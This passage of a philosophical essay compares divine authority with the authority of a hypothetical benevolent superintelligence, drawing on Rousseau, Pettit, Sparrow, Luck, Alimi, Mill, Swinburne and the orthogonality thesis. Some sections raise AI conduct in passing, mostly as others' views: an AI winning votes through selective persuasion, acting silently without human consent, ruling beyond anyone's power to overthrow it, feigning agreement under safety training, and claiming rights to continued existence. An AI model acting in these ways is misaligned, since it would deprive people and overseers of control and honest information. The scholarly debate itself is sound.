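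If this is right, an agreement can limit a ruler's authority as well as create it. God knew the answer about the oven, but the rabbis understood the covenant as giving them the job of deciding such cases.

A Jerusalem Post essayist also uses the story to caution against deferring to AI, and asks why we should preserve human deliberation if AI diagnoses cancer better than any radiologist and settles disputes more fairly than any judge. The two examples need different answers. A majority of sages can settle whether an oven is legally impure because the law makes their ruling final, but no majority can settle whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. A hospital that lets AI read its scans is accepting an expert's word, and the sages' ruling is no objection to that.

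### Rousseau's lawgiver

In book II, chapter 7 of *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau describes something very like a benevolent superintelligence. He writes that finding the best laws for a nation would take a superior intelligence that saw all the human passions without feeling any of them. It would be quite unlike us yet know us thoroughly. Its happiness wouldn't depend on us, but it would be willing to concern itself with ours. Rousseau concludes that it would take gods to give laws to human beings.

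He then says that whoever drafts the laws has no right to enact them. That right belongs to the people, who can't give it away even if they want to. He cites Lycurgus, who gave up his throne before giving Sparta its laws, and the Greek cities that had foreigners draft theirs.

Rousseau gives two reasons for this. First, a lawgiver who also ruled would let his own passions into the laws. This reason wouldn't apply to an intelligence without passions. Second, only the general will, the will of the people as a body aiming at their common good, can oblige individuals, and nobody can be sure that a private person's will agrees with it until the people have voted freely. A superintelligence might be sure before the vote, but its certainty, like the heavenly voice, could not replace the people's decision even if it was accurate about the result.

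Rousseau also saw a difficulty that he didn't really solve. Good laws make people wise, but people need to be wise already to see that the laws are good. The lawgiver may not use force, and the people won't understand his arguments. So Rousseau says the lawgiver needs an authority that can "persuade without convincing", and that the founders of nations have therefore credited their own laws to the gods. The people would then vote freely for the laws because they believed a false story about who wrote them.

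### Accepting an AI's rule

Murphy's theory fits a superintelligence well. People could have excellent reasons to submit to an AI, and it would have authority over those who did. Its authority would be most useful for settling questions where reasons don't favour one answer, as God settles the day of rest. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that some of those questions are the ones we should be least willing to hand over. Samuel discusses the case of a woman who wants to be both a nun and a mother. Neither choice is better, and Chang thinks that people become who they are by committing themselves in such cases. She would like an AI to recognise such a choice and hand it back, though many nuns would say that they let God decide.

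#### Who would have to accept

If each household decides for itself, the flood adviser gains authority only over the households that accept it. That falls short of a right to rule, which covers a whole population. Household-by-household acceptance is also of little help in an evacuation if half the town has accepted one adviser and half another. A vote could commit everyone, but only because the townspeople already belong to a town whose votes bind them. Humanity as a whole has no assembly whose votes bind everyone. A parliament could appoint an AI to run its country's rivers, but the AI would have only the authority parliament had given it, and so none over the foreigners downstream.

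Yudkowsky told Samuel he would be broadly comfortable with a superintelligence deciding even whether to drop a bomb if "80 percent of humanity would be 80 percent coherent" about what they would want knowing everything it knew. This test doesn't require asking anyone, and he added that it might be best for the AI to act silently, so that nobody had to choose whether to listen to it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because she would have agreed, but if she is awake he has to ask her. Yudkowsky can accept this, since he doesn't think the system would have moral authority, but then his test only determines when the AI should act and doesn't put anyone under its authority.

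*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) proposes an actual contract between humans and AIs. Sekatskaya asks the reader to imagine waking up as a highly intelligent being whose designers threaten to destroy it unless it adopts their values. The threat is like the one in the story of the mountain, with humans in God's place. She thinks the natural response would be mistrust, and that today's safety training teaches AIs to feign agreement. She would give AIs legal rights to continue existing, to own their weights (the numbers that make up the network), and to have the computing power they need. In return, they would pay taxes and be held responsible for breaking the law.

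Neither side would rule the other under this contract, so it wouldn't give an AI a right to command. But her argument for signing it raises Rav Aha's question about humans too. She says that averting a hostile AI takeover is reason enough for humans to agree. If the AIs are the danger, humans would be signing under threat, like Israel under the mountain. The contract might still be wise, as a peace treaty with a stronger neighbour can be, but people who signed it out of fear would have grounds for a protest.

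#### Later generations

Suppose a town accepts the adviser's rule by a free and unanimous vote, and fifty years later all the voters are dead. Rousseau held that yesterday's law doesn't bind today, but that the people's silence counts as consent if they could have repealed it. He wanted regular assemblies to open with a vote on whether to keep the present form of government. Swan finds much the same practice in the Bible.

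The town could easily hold a vote every seven years, but it might no longer be able to say no. Chang warns that if machines make most of our decisions, our skills and our sense of what matters will atrophy. After fifty years of perfect forecasts, nobody in the town may know how to read the river. David Hume made a similar point against Locke's claim that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared such people to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The adviser hasn't threatened anybody, but its success has made refusal nearly as dangerous as it was under the mountain.

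An adviser that wanted its renewals to count as acceptance would have to keep the town able to manage without it. It might train human forecasters and let them run the flood defences one year in every seven. The forecasters would make mistakes, and some people might lose their homes so that the rest could have a real choice. A benevolent adviser might reasonably hesitate over that.

#### Acceptance won by persuasion

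Even a town that could refuse the adviser might not get the chance to think the decision through if the adviser argued its own case. AI systems can already change people's minds about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%. The training worked largely by packing conversations with information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

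These results don't show that an AI could persuade a country to submit to it, because changing one's mind about a political issue is a much smaller step than accepting a ruler, and a shift of opinion after one conversation may fade. But they suggest that a speaker can be skilled at persuading without caring about the truth, as Rousseau's phrase about persuading without convincing implies.

Persuasion isn't duress, and a woman who accepts an operation because her doctor explained it brilliantly has still accepted it. But acceptance means less when the persuader could have won agreement to any proposal. If the adviser could get 90% of the town to vote for its rule, and could equally have got 90% to vote for rule by its rival or against any rule by machines, the result depends on what the adviser wanted and very little on what the voters would have thought of the proposal on their own. Their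 vote is therefore not an independent check on the adviser.

Even an adviser that never says anything false could steer voters by choosing which true things to mention first, since it would know how each voter was likely to react. A rival AI could argue the opposite case, but if one AI were more skilled, it might win for that reason alone.

The town could instead ask the adviser to stay silent during the campaign, much as Lycurgus gave up his throne before offering his laws. This would keep the adviser's skill from swaying the vote, but the townspeople would have to judge the most important proposal ever put to them without help from the party that understood it best.

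## The view that a perfectly good ruler would still dominate

If an adviser could win any vote it chose to fight, the town would have only formal control over it. Many people would accept this as long as the adviser kept serving them well, but republican political philosophers would object. They take their name from the Roman republic, not the American party, and they think a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere with her at will, even if he never does. On their view, no amount of goodness in a ruler makes up for the subjects' lack of control over it.

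### Pettit on freedom

The most influential modern republican is the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It has the capacity to interfere with the other party.
2. It can interfere on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other party is in a position to make.

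Because the first condition is about capacity, a master who never gives his slave an order still dominates him. Pettit says that a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes is also unfree, because the rider still holds the reins. The third condition allows domination to be partial. A boss who can sack people for how they vote dominates them in that choice, but not in choices such as what to cook.

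In the second condition, Pettit calls power "arbitrary" when the people subject to it don't control it, so even a careful and well-meant decision can be arbitrary. In one of his examples, a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. That evening he begs for the key and she refuses. She interferes with him but doesn't dominate him, because he set the terms and can change them. Similarly, a law against drunk driving doesn't dominate citizens who can challenge it in court, campaign against it and vote out the government that passed it.

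The main rival to the republican view of freedom is what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, on which a person is free so long as nobody stops her from doing what she wants. A slave with an indulgent master would then be quite free. Republicans think this misses what is wrong with his position, since he has to take care every day not to annoy his master.

The philosopher Thomas Simpson objects that if people are unfree whenever others could interfere with them, nobody has ever been free, because enough of a person's neighbours could always band together and overpower her. Republicans can reply that neighbours who haven't organised aren't an agent that can decide to interfere, and that the law would stand in the way of any who did organise. That reply wouldn't apply to a superintelligence, because it would be a single agent and no law could stop it unless it chose to comply.

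### Sparrow on friendly AI

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that we would want this. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if our owners were kind. In *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, Luck (2024) uses an analogy to explain why the disagreement matters. Most of us board planes even though a few crash, because we expect to arrive safely if all goes well. If the best we could expect was to be hijacked and released after a few traumatic days, we would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash.

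Sparrow applies Pettit's account to a superintelligence that wants the best for us. He says that a benevolent dictator who interferes only when it is in our interests "is still a dictator". He does not think the AI could avoid this by asking us what we want and carrying it out, as a civil service carries out a parliament's decisions. He argues that a state's power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". The government must give citizens reasons, and citizens who reject them must be able to act, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. The researchers who most want AI to be friendly tend to share this doubt, since its friendliness would matter less if we could easily stop it.

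Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which holds that citizens of a free society can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, even if some are rich and others poor. He notes that a superintelligence would have cameras instead of eyes, and that we would be tempted to pander to it as dogs and cats please us so that we will feed them.

The test is more persuasive about fear than about inequality. A patient can look a brilliant surgeon in the eye because he can't operate without her permission and has to answer to a court if he does. The gap in ability doesn't make her his pet, so being far less intelligent than an AI wouldn't by itself make us its pets. We would be its pets only if nobody could hold it accountable.

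An AI that only changed the world's background rules would dominate us without claiming any authority. Authority can also exist without domination. A Sunday league football referee can send a player off, but the clubs can replace him next season if they don't like how he referees.

### Luck's argument from God

Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in steps, which in outline are these:

1. We should want to be free.
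2. If so, we shouldn't want anything to dominate us.
3. If so, we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow supports the third step by arguing that even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices. Luck then replaces the AI with God. If the argument still works, we shouldn't want God to exist either. Many people do want God to exist, including some who don't believe he does, so they have to reject a premise or find a relevant difference between God and the AI.

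To avoid disputes about scripture, Luck uses Richard Swinburne's account of God as a being who can do anything, knows everything and is perfectly free, meaning that nothing irrational influences him. Swinburne argues that such a being would also be perfectly good, because he would always know the best thing to do and nothing would tempt him to do anything else.

Luck goes through Sparrow's points and concludes that they all apply to God, who has more power and intelligence than any AI. God would interfere only for good reasons, but so would a friendly AI, and we would control neither. God might consult us before sending a flood, but we couldn't remove him from power if he ignored our answer. We also couldn't look him in the eye as an equal.

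#### A ruler that can't want to harm us

Believers may have a reply that Luck doesn't pursue. Sparrow considers the proposal that developers could guarantee an AI's friendliness, so that it never wanted to act against us. He says this wouldn't be enough, because the AI could still harm us if it wanted to. To keep our freedom, we would need an AI that couldn't act against our interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. Sparrow doubts that such a machine would count as an agent or that anyone could build one. He also warns that its fixed idea of our interests might differ from ours.

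Luck argues that a being can be an agent even if it can't have immoral desires. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Theists think God can't have an immoral desire, but they don't deny that he is an agent.

This is convincing, but it also seems to help the believer. If we are free under a ruler who cannot want to harm us, and God is good by nature, then perhaps God doesn't dominate us, and an AI would do so only because we couldn't give it a character as fixed as God's.

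This reply has two problems. God's nature may rule out immoral desires, but it doesn't rule out acting against our interests. In Genesis, God drowns almost everyone, and most believers think he was right to. Sparrow's concession also fits badly with Pettit's theory, in which domination depends on whether we control the power, not on whether something else restrains it. If a slave-owner took a drug that made him incapable of cruelty, his slaves would have less to fear but still couldn't leave. A consistent republican should probably say that an AI with unchangeable good motives would dominate us, and that God does too. If so, Luck's comparison holds, though on a stricter standard than the one Sparrow uses.

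#### Two futures

Finding no relevant difference, Luck rejects the first premise as it stands. He imagines two futures in which humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and uses it to create technologies that profoundly change people and make them decadent. In both, people decide to protect their luxury by attacking any alien civilisation that has, or is close to having, its own superintelligence. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when that is appropriate, and it stops the attack.

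Luck thinks the future in which the AI stops us is better, even though the AI dominates us in it. He concludes that we should want optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while the AI can still step in when it should. It wouldn't step in to prevent every wrong. Luck says that stopping a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly isn't worth the loss of the parent's freedom, but stopping a parent from burning a child with a cigarette is.

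The future in which the AI stops the attack is clearly better, but the example is an easy case for Luck because the humans' attack would have victims. Republicans have never thought that freedom includes the freedom to dominate others. Humanity could give an AI a limited mandate to prevent wars of aggression, much as the man gave his friend the key to the drinks cupboard, and the AI would then interfere without dominating anyone.

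Luck can reply that his corrupted humans would ask for the key back and, if they were patient enough to wait out the notice period, carry out the massacre. To be sure of preventing it, the AI needs a power that they can't take away. Keeping control of such a power therefore conflicts with protecting others from ourselves. Constitutions face the same conflict on a smaller scale. Germany's forbids any amendment that would abandon the protection of human dignity, however large the majority, but it also lets the German people replace it with another constitution. People could not replace Luck's AI in this way.

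The example also assumes that the AI is right. In a third possible future, people are preparing to defend themselves, and the AI mistakes this for aggression and disarms them shortly before an invasion. Whether we should want a superintelligence that nobody can stop depends on how likely the third future is compared with Luck's second. Luck admits that he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would try to optimise our freedom.

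He also concludes that if a friendly superintelligence would be bad, this wouldn't be because it left us less free, provided it was the right kind of agent. His argument doesn't quite support this. Even if stopping a massacre justifies some loss of freedom, the loss is still bad, and a smaller benefit, such as shorter hospital queues, might not justify it.

Luck ends with an example that republicans may find harder to answer. Suppose a distant alien civilisation is so advanced that it could interfere in our choices, and so wise and good that it would do so only when this was right. Luck thinks that wanting it not to exist would be suspect, and a particularly bad case of putting humans first. A republican can answer that she wishes the aliens well and objects only to their power over us, so she would like them to be out of reach or subject to some control on our part. This answer is harder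 to give about God, because on most accounts a God who had less power wouldn't be God.

#### Parents

Luck also appeals to Anca Gheaus's work on raising children to show that domination is sometimes acceptable. Gheaus argues that parents will always dominate their young children to some degree, because removing every opportunity for parents to misuse their power would also destroy the intimacy that children need. She concludes that we should choose the least dominating arrangement that still gives children adequate care.

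Luck accepts that adults differ from children, who eventually outgrow their parents' authority, and uses parental authority only to show that some domination is permissible. But Gheaus's argument works because children have no less dominating way of getting what they need. Under her standard, an AI would fail if people could get the same benefits from a machine with less power over them, such as one that forecast floods but couldn't open the dam. Luck asks how much freedom we could have alongside a good dominator, but says little about whether we need one.

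#### A rejoinder

Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, replied that Luck's approach is highly problematic if we understand how a superintelligence works, and even more so if we don't. Not understanding it would be worse because people couldn't follow its reasons, a problem Rost raises about rulers, and so couldn't tell whether their freedom was optimal or merely reduced.

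People could understand exactly how the AI worked and still have no say in how much freedom they should have. Its developers might have trained it to recognise certain reasons for interfering, and if so, they would have made that decision for everyone else.

### Alimi on God as a master

While Luck asks whether we should want God to exist, Toni Alimi argues in *Divine Domination* (*Religious Studies*, 2025) that God's relationship with human beings is unjust, because God dominates them and relationships of domination are unjust. He directs this argument at classical theism, which describes God as all-powerful, sovereign, personal, present everywhere and independent of everything else.

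Hobbes took the book of Job to show that God's power entitles him to afflict the innocent. Alimi thinks that Job is complaining about this very power. Job learns that he has been on trial only when his punishment begins. His accuser is also his judge, and he has no one above God to appeal to. If a human official held both roles, Job could at least try to fight or run away. God's goodness may make things worse, because someone who believes that God is perfectly good can't in good conscience accuse him of injustice. She therefore loses the option of protesting, which even very weak people usually have.

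Alimi argues that God meets Pettit's three conditions, and adds that believers themselves describe their relationship with God as that of slaves to a master. The Arabic name Abdullah, the Hebrew Obadiah and the Greek Theodoulos all mean "slave of God". Slaves in Haiti overthrew their masters, and tens of thousands of people escaped slavery in the United States, but nobody can overthrow God or leave his jurisdiction.

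#### Benefits and status

Some believers would answer that people are like children who need someone wiser to look after them. Alimi replies with an example from the American South before the Civil War. A white man finds an abandoned black child in the woods and takes her home as his slave. He treats her gently. Every other master she might have would be crueller, and smuggling her to the North would risk her recapture. This is the best life she can reasonably hope for, but Alimi says her slavery is still unjust.

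If he is right, Luck's two futures don't answer the complaint about injustice. People could want the AI to stop the war, just as the child might prefer this master to all the others, and still call its uncontrolled power over them unjust.

A believer might say instead that God is so much greater than we are that he may treat us in ways we may not treat one another, just as people do things to laboratory rats that would be torture if done to human beings. Alimi answers with a version of H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* in which humanity has split into two species, the noble and intelligent Eloi and the vicious and stupid Morlocks. The Morlocks can still recognise mistreatment and complain about it, and Alimi thinks it would be unjust for the Eloi to enslave them. If so, a superintelligence couldn't justify dominating us on the grounds that its mind was much better than ours.

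#### Power that can't go wrong

The most serious objection is that domination is unjust because it puts people at risk of mistreatment, and a perfectly good God couldn't mistreat anyone. Alimi replies that goodness doesn't rule out acting against a person's interests. He imagines having two children, Jack and Diane, who both need something they can't share. If Diane, who is stronger, grabbed it, he might take it from her and give it to Jack even though he loves her.

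In the same way, God might act against one person's interests to benefit someone else. Theists often respond to the problem of evil by saying that God allows suffering for the sake of greater goods, or that we can't expect to understand his reasons. Alimi thinks that the better these defences are, the worse the problem of domination gets, because they imply that God might do almost anything to anyone for reasons nobody can foresee.

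This shows that God could act against our interests, but not that he could treat us unjustly. Diane can't complain of injustice if her father was fair. So Alimi must also claim that uncontrolled power is unjust in itself, even when held by someone who could never misuse it. The case of the rescued child gives that claim only limited support. Her master claims to own her, and the law would let him sell her. It is hard to imagine his power without imagining how he could abuse it, so our judgement that her slavery is unjust may depend partly on that possibility.

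Alimi warns that anyone who denies that domination is inherently unjust must also deny that slavery is unjust insofar as it is a form of domination. A theist may accept this, because slavery is unjust for many other reasons. Slave-owners treated people as goods, took their labour and sold their children.

#### Could God give up control?

Alimi thinks that if God can't avoid dominating us, creating human beings was at best "morally tragic", meaning that it brought about an injustice even if it was the right thing overall. He doesn't claim to have refuted theism or fully solved the problem, and he invites theists to find a solution. He suggests that outside checks, such as laws that the public controls, may let parents govern their children without dominating them. Nobody can impose such checks on God, but God might give human beings the power to block his interference. A theist would then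 have to explain who has this power, how they can use it successfully and how God could still be sovereign and all-powerful.

The Talmud's story of the oven is a small example of what Alimi has in mind, since the sages overrule a heavenly voice and God accepts their ruling. But the power that uprooted the carob tree could also have flattened the building with the sages in it. If God has promised to respect their rulings and can't break a promise, his promise restrains him, but only because of his own character. A strict republican would say this isn't enough, since the people still can't enforce the promise. No arrangement with an omnipotent being could satisfy her, so a theist who accepts Alimi's challenge would have to defend the view that God can bind himself.

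*Reformed Theology and the Politics of Divine Authority* (2025), a conference paper about the tradition that goes back to John Calvin, identifies a group of Reformed thinkers who are mainly concerned with non-domination and want to remove domination from their theology.

### Worship and moral autonomy

The American philosopher James Rachels had objected to God on related grounds in the 1970s. Rachels, in *God and Moral Autonomy*, is concerned with what people would have to give up in order to worship God. Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), a philosophy blog, sets out his argument in three steps:

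1. Any being that is God must be a fitting object of worship.
2. No being could be a fitting object of worship, because worship would require people to abandon their moral autonomy.
3. So there is no God.

The second step depends on Rachels's view that worship involves a commitment to obey without qualification, since a worshipper who reserved the right to refuse wouldn't be treating God as God. An autonomous person does what she herself judges to be right, so she can't make that commitment to anyone.

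Rachels argues that a worshipper has committed herself to giving up her own judgement if God ever asks her to, even if God's only command is to follow her own conscience. This resembles Pettit's point about indulgent masters, since the worshipper is free to follow her conscience only because God allows it.

Philip Quinn replied in *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy* (1975) that the argument is unsound. A worshipper can hold that she must obey every genuine command of God, and that a command can't be genuine if she firmly judges it wrong after careful reflection. She then obeys God without exception while always using her own judgement.

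This is a good reply for many believers, but it means that Abraham should have refused to sacrifice Isaac on the grounds that the voice couldn't be God's. Kant thought Abraham should have said this, but many Jews, Christians and Muslims admire him for being willing to obey. Quinn's reply also doesn't answer the complaint about domination. A worshipper who doesn't accept that a voice is God's keeps her autonomy, but she can't stop the speaker from doing as he likes with her.

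Nobody has to worship a benevolent superintelligence, so Rachels's argument applies only if the superintelligence demands unqualified obedience. Sparrow's argument also covers a superintelligence that demands nothing.

### Illegitimate rule and a bad life

These arguments contain two complaints. The first is that the ruler's power is illegitimate, because nobody should have that kind of power over people who can't control it. The second is that living under the ruler would be bad for people, whether or not it wrongs them. A woman may have no right to object to her landlord living upstairs, but she may still sleep badly because of it. Alimi makes the first complaint, and Sparrow seems to make both.

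Guy Kahane's *Should We Want God to Exist?* (2011) concerns only whether God's existence would be good. It begins from Thomas Nagel's remark that he hopes there is no God because "I don't want the universe to be like that". Kahane argues that anti-theism, his name for the view that we should want God not to exist, is coherent and might be correct. An anti-theist needn't think that God would do anything wrong. Kahane thinks that God's existence would make the world far worse in some respects, though probably not overall, and that it would make some people's lives worse overall. For example, someone who has built her life around being nobody's subordinate would find that she had been one all along. *Should We Want God Not to Exist?* (2012), which Luck co-wrote long before he wrote about AI, offers a new defence of the hope that there is no God.

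Some philosophers think that anti-theism is incoherent because God wouldn't permit pointless evils, so any drawback of his existence would have to be necessary for a greater good. Kahane, in *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, replies that this argument relies on an ambiguity. A houseguest illustrates one way it could fail. A perfect guest would cause only the inconveniences that were unavoidable given that he was staying, but it doesn't follow that his hosts were better off for having him.

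Kahane (2018), in *If There Is a Hole, It Is Not God Shaped*, adds that the things that might make God's existence attractive, such as cosmic justice or an afterlife, could exist without God, and concludes that the most desirable possible worlds are godless. The same argument could apply to an AI ruler. People who hope for one mostly want what it would bring, such as cures for diseases and protection from floods, and an AI with no power over them might supply both. Scott Alexander would answer that only something that ruled everyone could provide peace and an end to ruinous competition. This is partly a factual dispute about what weaker institutions can achieve.

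#### Mill's good despot

The classic argument that people would live worse under a perfect ruler comes from John Stuart Mill. In chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he attacks the common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot. He points out that the despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good, because he would need accurate information about every district and have to find honest and able people to run them. Mill then grants him these nearly superhuman abilities and asks what would become of his subjects.

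Mill thinks the subjects of a good despot would become "a mentally passive people". Few would bother to think about public affairs if their thinking never had any effect. They would also become morally narrower, because a person who has nothing to do for his country won't care about it. Mill compares leaving things to the government with leaving them to Providence, since in both cases people stop caring about them and treat bad results as natural disasters. He concludes that in a civilised country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it saps people's energies more. As an example, he says the rule of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius.

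Mill also considers a despot who allows a free press and lets local people manage local business. Sooner or later, public opinion will turn against one of his policies. If he gives way, he stops being a despot and becomes a constitutional king. If he doesn't, he must either suppress his opponents or live in permanent conflict with them.

Mill's worries that a despot would lack information and honest officials wouldn't apply to a superintelligence. He also predicts that despotism would make people passive, but the AI could take that into account, just as an omniscient adviser would respect Raz's proviso about deciding for oneself. Mill's dilemma about whether the ruler should defer to the people or overrule them would still arise whenever they wanted something that the AI thought was a serious mistake.

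The strength of Mill's objection depends on how much the AI does. Suppose a superintelligence could stop anyone from doing anything, but never does. People run their own towns, sit on juries and argue in parliaments as they do now. Mill would have little to object to unless knowing that the AI was there made people careless. For Pettit, the AI would dominate people as completely as if it intervened every day.

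Suppose instead that a town can dismiss its adviser on any day by a show of hands, and that the townspeople have kept the skills to manage without it. They take every question to it anyway, from the school budget to whom they should marry, because its answers are always better than theirs. The adviser doesn't dominate them, so they have no complaint under Pettit's theory. Mill would think they were living badly, and the power to dismiss the adviser wouldn't help them unless they wanted to use it.

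## Where the comparison between God and an AI fails

Sparrow's case against a friendly AI closely resembles Alimi's case against God, which can obscure how different an AI and God would be. The resemblance has also led people to use one as a guide to the other. In an unpublished draft, *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, Barta (2023) argues that theologians have already studied minds far greater than ours, so AI researchers can borrow their results. He calls this "applied theology", a phrase he takes from the novelist Vernor Vinge.

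God's power, knowledge and goodness are unlimited, but a machine is physical and finite, so Barta describes a godlike superintelligence as one that is as powerful, knowledgeable and good as physics allows. He then asks whether one machine could reach all three limits.

In J. L. Mackie's version of the problem of evil, God cannot exist, because a God who knew about evil, could prevent it and wanted to prevent it would have done so. Barta grants that theologians have found answers to this argument, and thinks they can always look for another because nothing limits what a metaphysical being might be like. Engineers don't have that freedom. For example, beyond a certain point they can't make an engine more powerful without making it heavier. The designs at this limit, where improving one quality makes another worse, form the Pareto frontier.

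Barta thinks a godlike machine would probably be on this frontier, so the last gains in knowledge or power would make it somewhat less good. He suggests that a machine that learned enough might conclude that there are no moral truths, and that one that became strong enough might decide that morality is a code for weak beings who are roughly equal, and stop applying it to itself. He concludes that nobody should be allowed to try to build a superintelligence without an airtight proof that an aligned one is possible.

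The argument shows at most that the most powerful machine possible would not also be the best one possible. Physics probably doesn't allow a car that is both the fastest and the cheapest to run, but many cars today are both faster and cheaper to run than most cars of 1950. A benevolent superintelligence only has to be much wiser than we are and reliably good, which may be possible well short of the physical limits. Barta makes a stronger point when he says that those limits apply to the machine and not to God. Theologians can argue about what God must be like, but a machine's character depends on what people manage to build.

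### Goodness that could not fail

Most theists think that God could not have been anything but good. Richard Swinburne, whose account of God Luck uses, tries to prove this. He doesn't begin with the idea of a perfect being, because he thinks people's intuitions about perfection conflict. Some medieval thinkers thought it more perfect never to change, for example, while Swinburne would rather deal with a God who can change his plans in response to what people do. In Swinburne (2022), in *God's Moral Goodness*, he argues instead that the simplest explanation of the universe is an everlasting, omnipotent person, and then derives that person's goodness:

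1. Inclinations that he hasn't chosen, such as laziness or spite, have no influence on an omnipotent being.
2. He knows which of the actions open to him are good, and which are better than others.
3. Anyone who believes that an action is good has some motivation to do it, and anyone who believes that one action is better than another has more motivation to do the better one.
4. So he always does the best action available, because nothing pulls him the other way.

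The third step applies to us too. A man who knows that he ought to visit his sick mother has some motivation to go, but may stay on the sofa because he is lazy. God has nothing like laziness to overcome. Sometimes there is no best action, since however many stars God made, he could have made more. Swinburne says that in such cases God does a good action, and that he never does a bad one.

Swinburne (2023) adds, in *Response to Papers Critiquing "God's Moral Goodness"*, that God has the power to do evil but can never exercise it. The philosopher T. J. Mawson points out that if we could want only what perfect goodness demands, this would seem to take power away from us, so theists have to explain why it doesn't take power away from God. Swinburne's first step suggests they could answer that God lacks only the inclinations that make people act against their own judgement, and that being free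 of those isn't a weakness.

#### Murphy's objection

In *God is Not Best-Acting*, Murphy (2022) finds a gap in the argument. God can know what he morally ought to do only if there is something he morally ought to do. Murphy thinks there isn't, because the usual explanations of why we must look after one another depend on features God lacks. Followers of Hobbes say that we are vulnerable and depend on one another, and followers of Hume appeal to human feelings. Kantians say that each of us is only one person among others, and Aristotelians say that caring for others is part of being a good member of our species.

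On Murphy's view, our good gives God reasons that he may act on but need not. He could prevent a flood for our sake, but he wouldn't need an excuse for letting it happen. Murphy still thinks that God never intends evil, though God may make use of an evil he foresees. Similarly, a man who buys life insurance for his family makes use of the fact that he will die without intending to die.

Swinburne answers that the same general principles of morality apply to God and to us, though they require different things of beings with different powers. He also thinks that helping creatures and protecting them from harm is part of what we mean by moral goodness. This is a reasonable point about what the term means, but Murphy can reply that God may be perfect without being good in that sense.

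If Murphy is right, perfection doesn't guarantee the loving God that Adams's theory needs. A superintelligence might have more of the features on Murphy's list than God does. If it needed people to run its power stations, it would have Hobbes's reason to treat them well, at least until it could do without them. If it had interests of its own, it might also count as one person among others. Even with such reasons, it might not treat people well.

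#### The orthogonality thesis

If Swinburne is right that perfect knowledge brings goodness, perhaps enough intelligence would make a machine good. People often seem to take this for granted. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that better-performing AI systems will also be safer and more moral.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to reach a goal, and by a final goal he means something an agent wants for its own sake. On this view, a superintelligence could devote itself entirely to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, an intelligent agent that urgently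 wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis can be true even if there are moral truths. Bostrom says that even if fully understanding morality would move anyone to act on it, an agent could be brilliant at planning and still lack the abilities needed for that understanding. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal could exist in our universe.

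In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues against the view that intelligence and morality develop together. In a short summary of the paper, he illustrates that view with an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis and that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria. This is weak evidence, because many of those who left, including Einstein, were Jewish and had good reason to fear for their lives.

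There are better arguments on that side. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if humans can reconsider whether their goals make sense, a superintelligence should be able to as well. Peter Railton suggests that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice other important facts may depend on each other, so engineers couldn't easily remove one ability without damaging the other.

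Dung replies that the thesis is about goals, not moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering moral questions without caring about the answers. If its only final goal were to make paperclips, it could reconsider that goal, but it would judge any change by whether it led to more paperclips, and adopting morality would almost always lead to fewer. People do sometimes change their deepest goals, but Dung answers that we don't revise our drives to eat and breathe, and that an AI's goals may come from a process unrelated to its reasoning.

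#### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström has suggested an argument closer to Swinburne's. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that we can know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being motivated to do it. A superintelligence would then know the moral truths and be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the claim about motivation.

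Dung thinks this misunderstands the claim about motivation, which is about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice about right and wrong but never feel any inclination to follow it. Philosophers who accept the claim don't deny that she could exist, but they say she isn't really making moral judgements when she uses moral words. They would say the same about a machine that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, but Dung remarks that this "is not comforting".

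Swinburne and Dung can both be right. An omniscient God would have genuine moral knowledge and not just the ability to say the right words, so on Swinburne's view he would have the motivation that comes with it. He would also have no unchosen inclinations opposing that motivation. Even an AI that made genuine moral judgements would start with inclinations that came from its training and that it hadn't chosen. They might outweigh its moral motivation, just as the man's laziness keeps him on the sofa.

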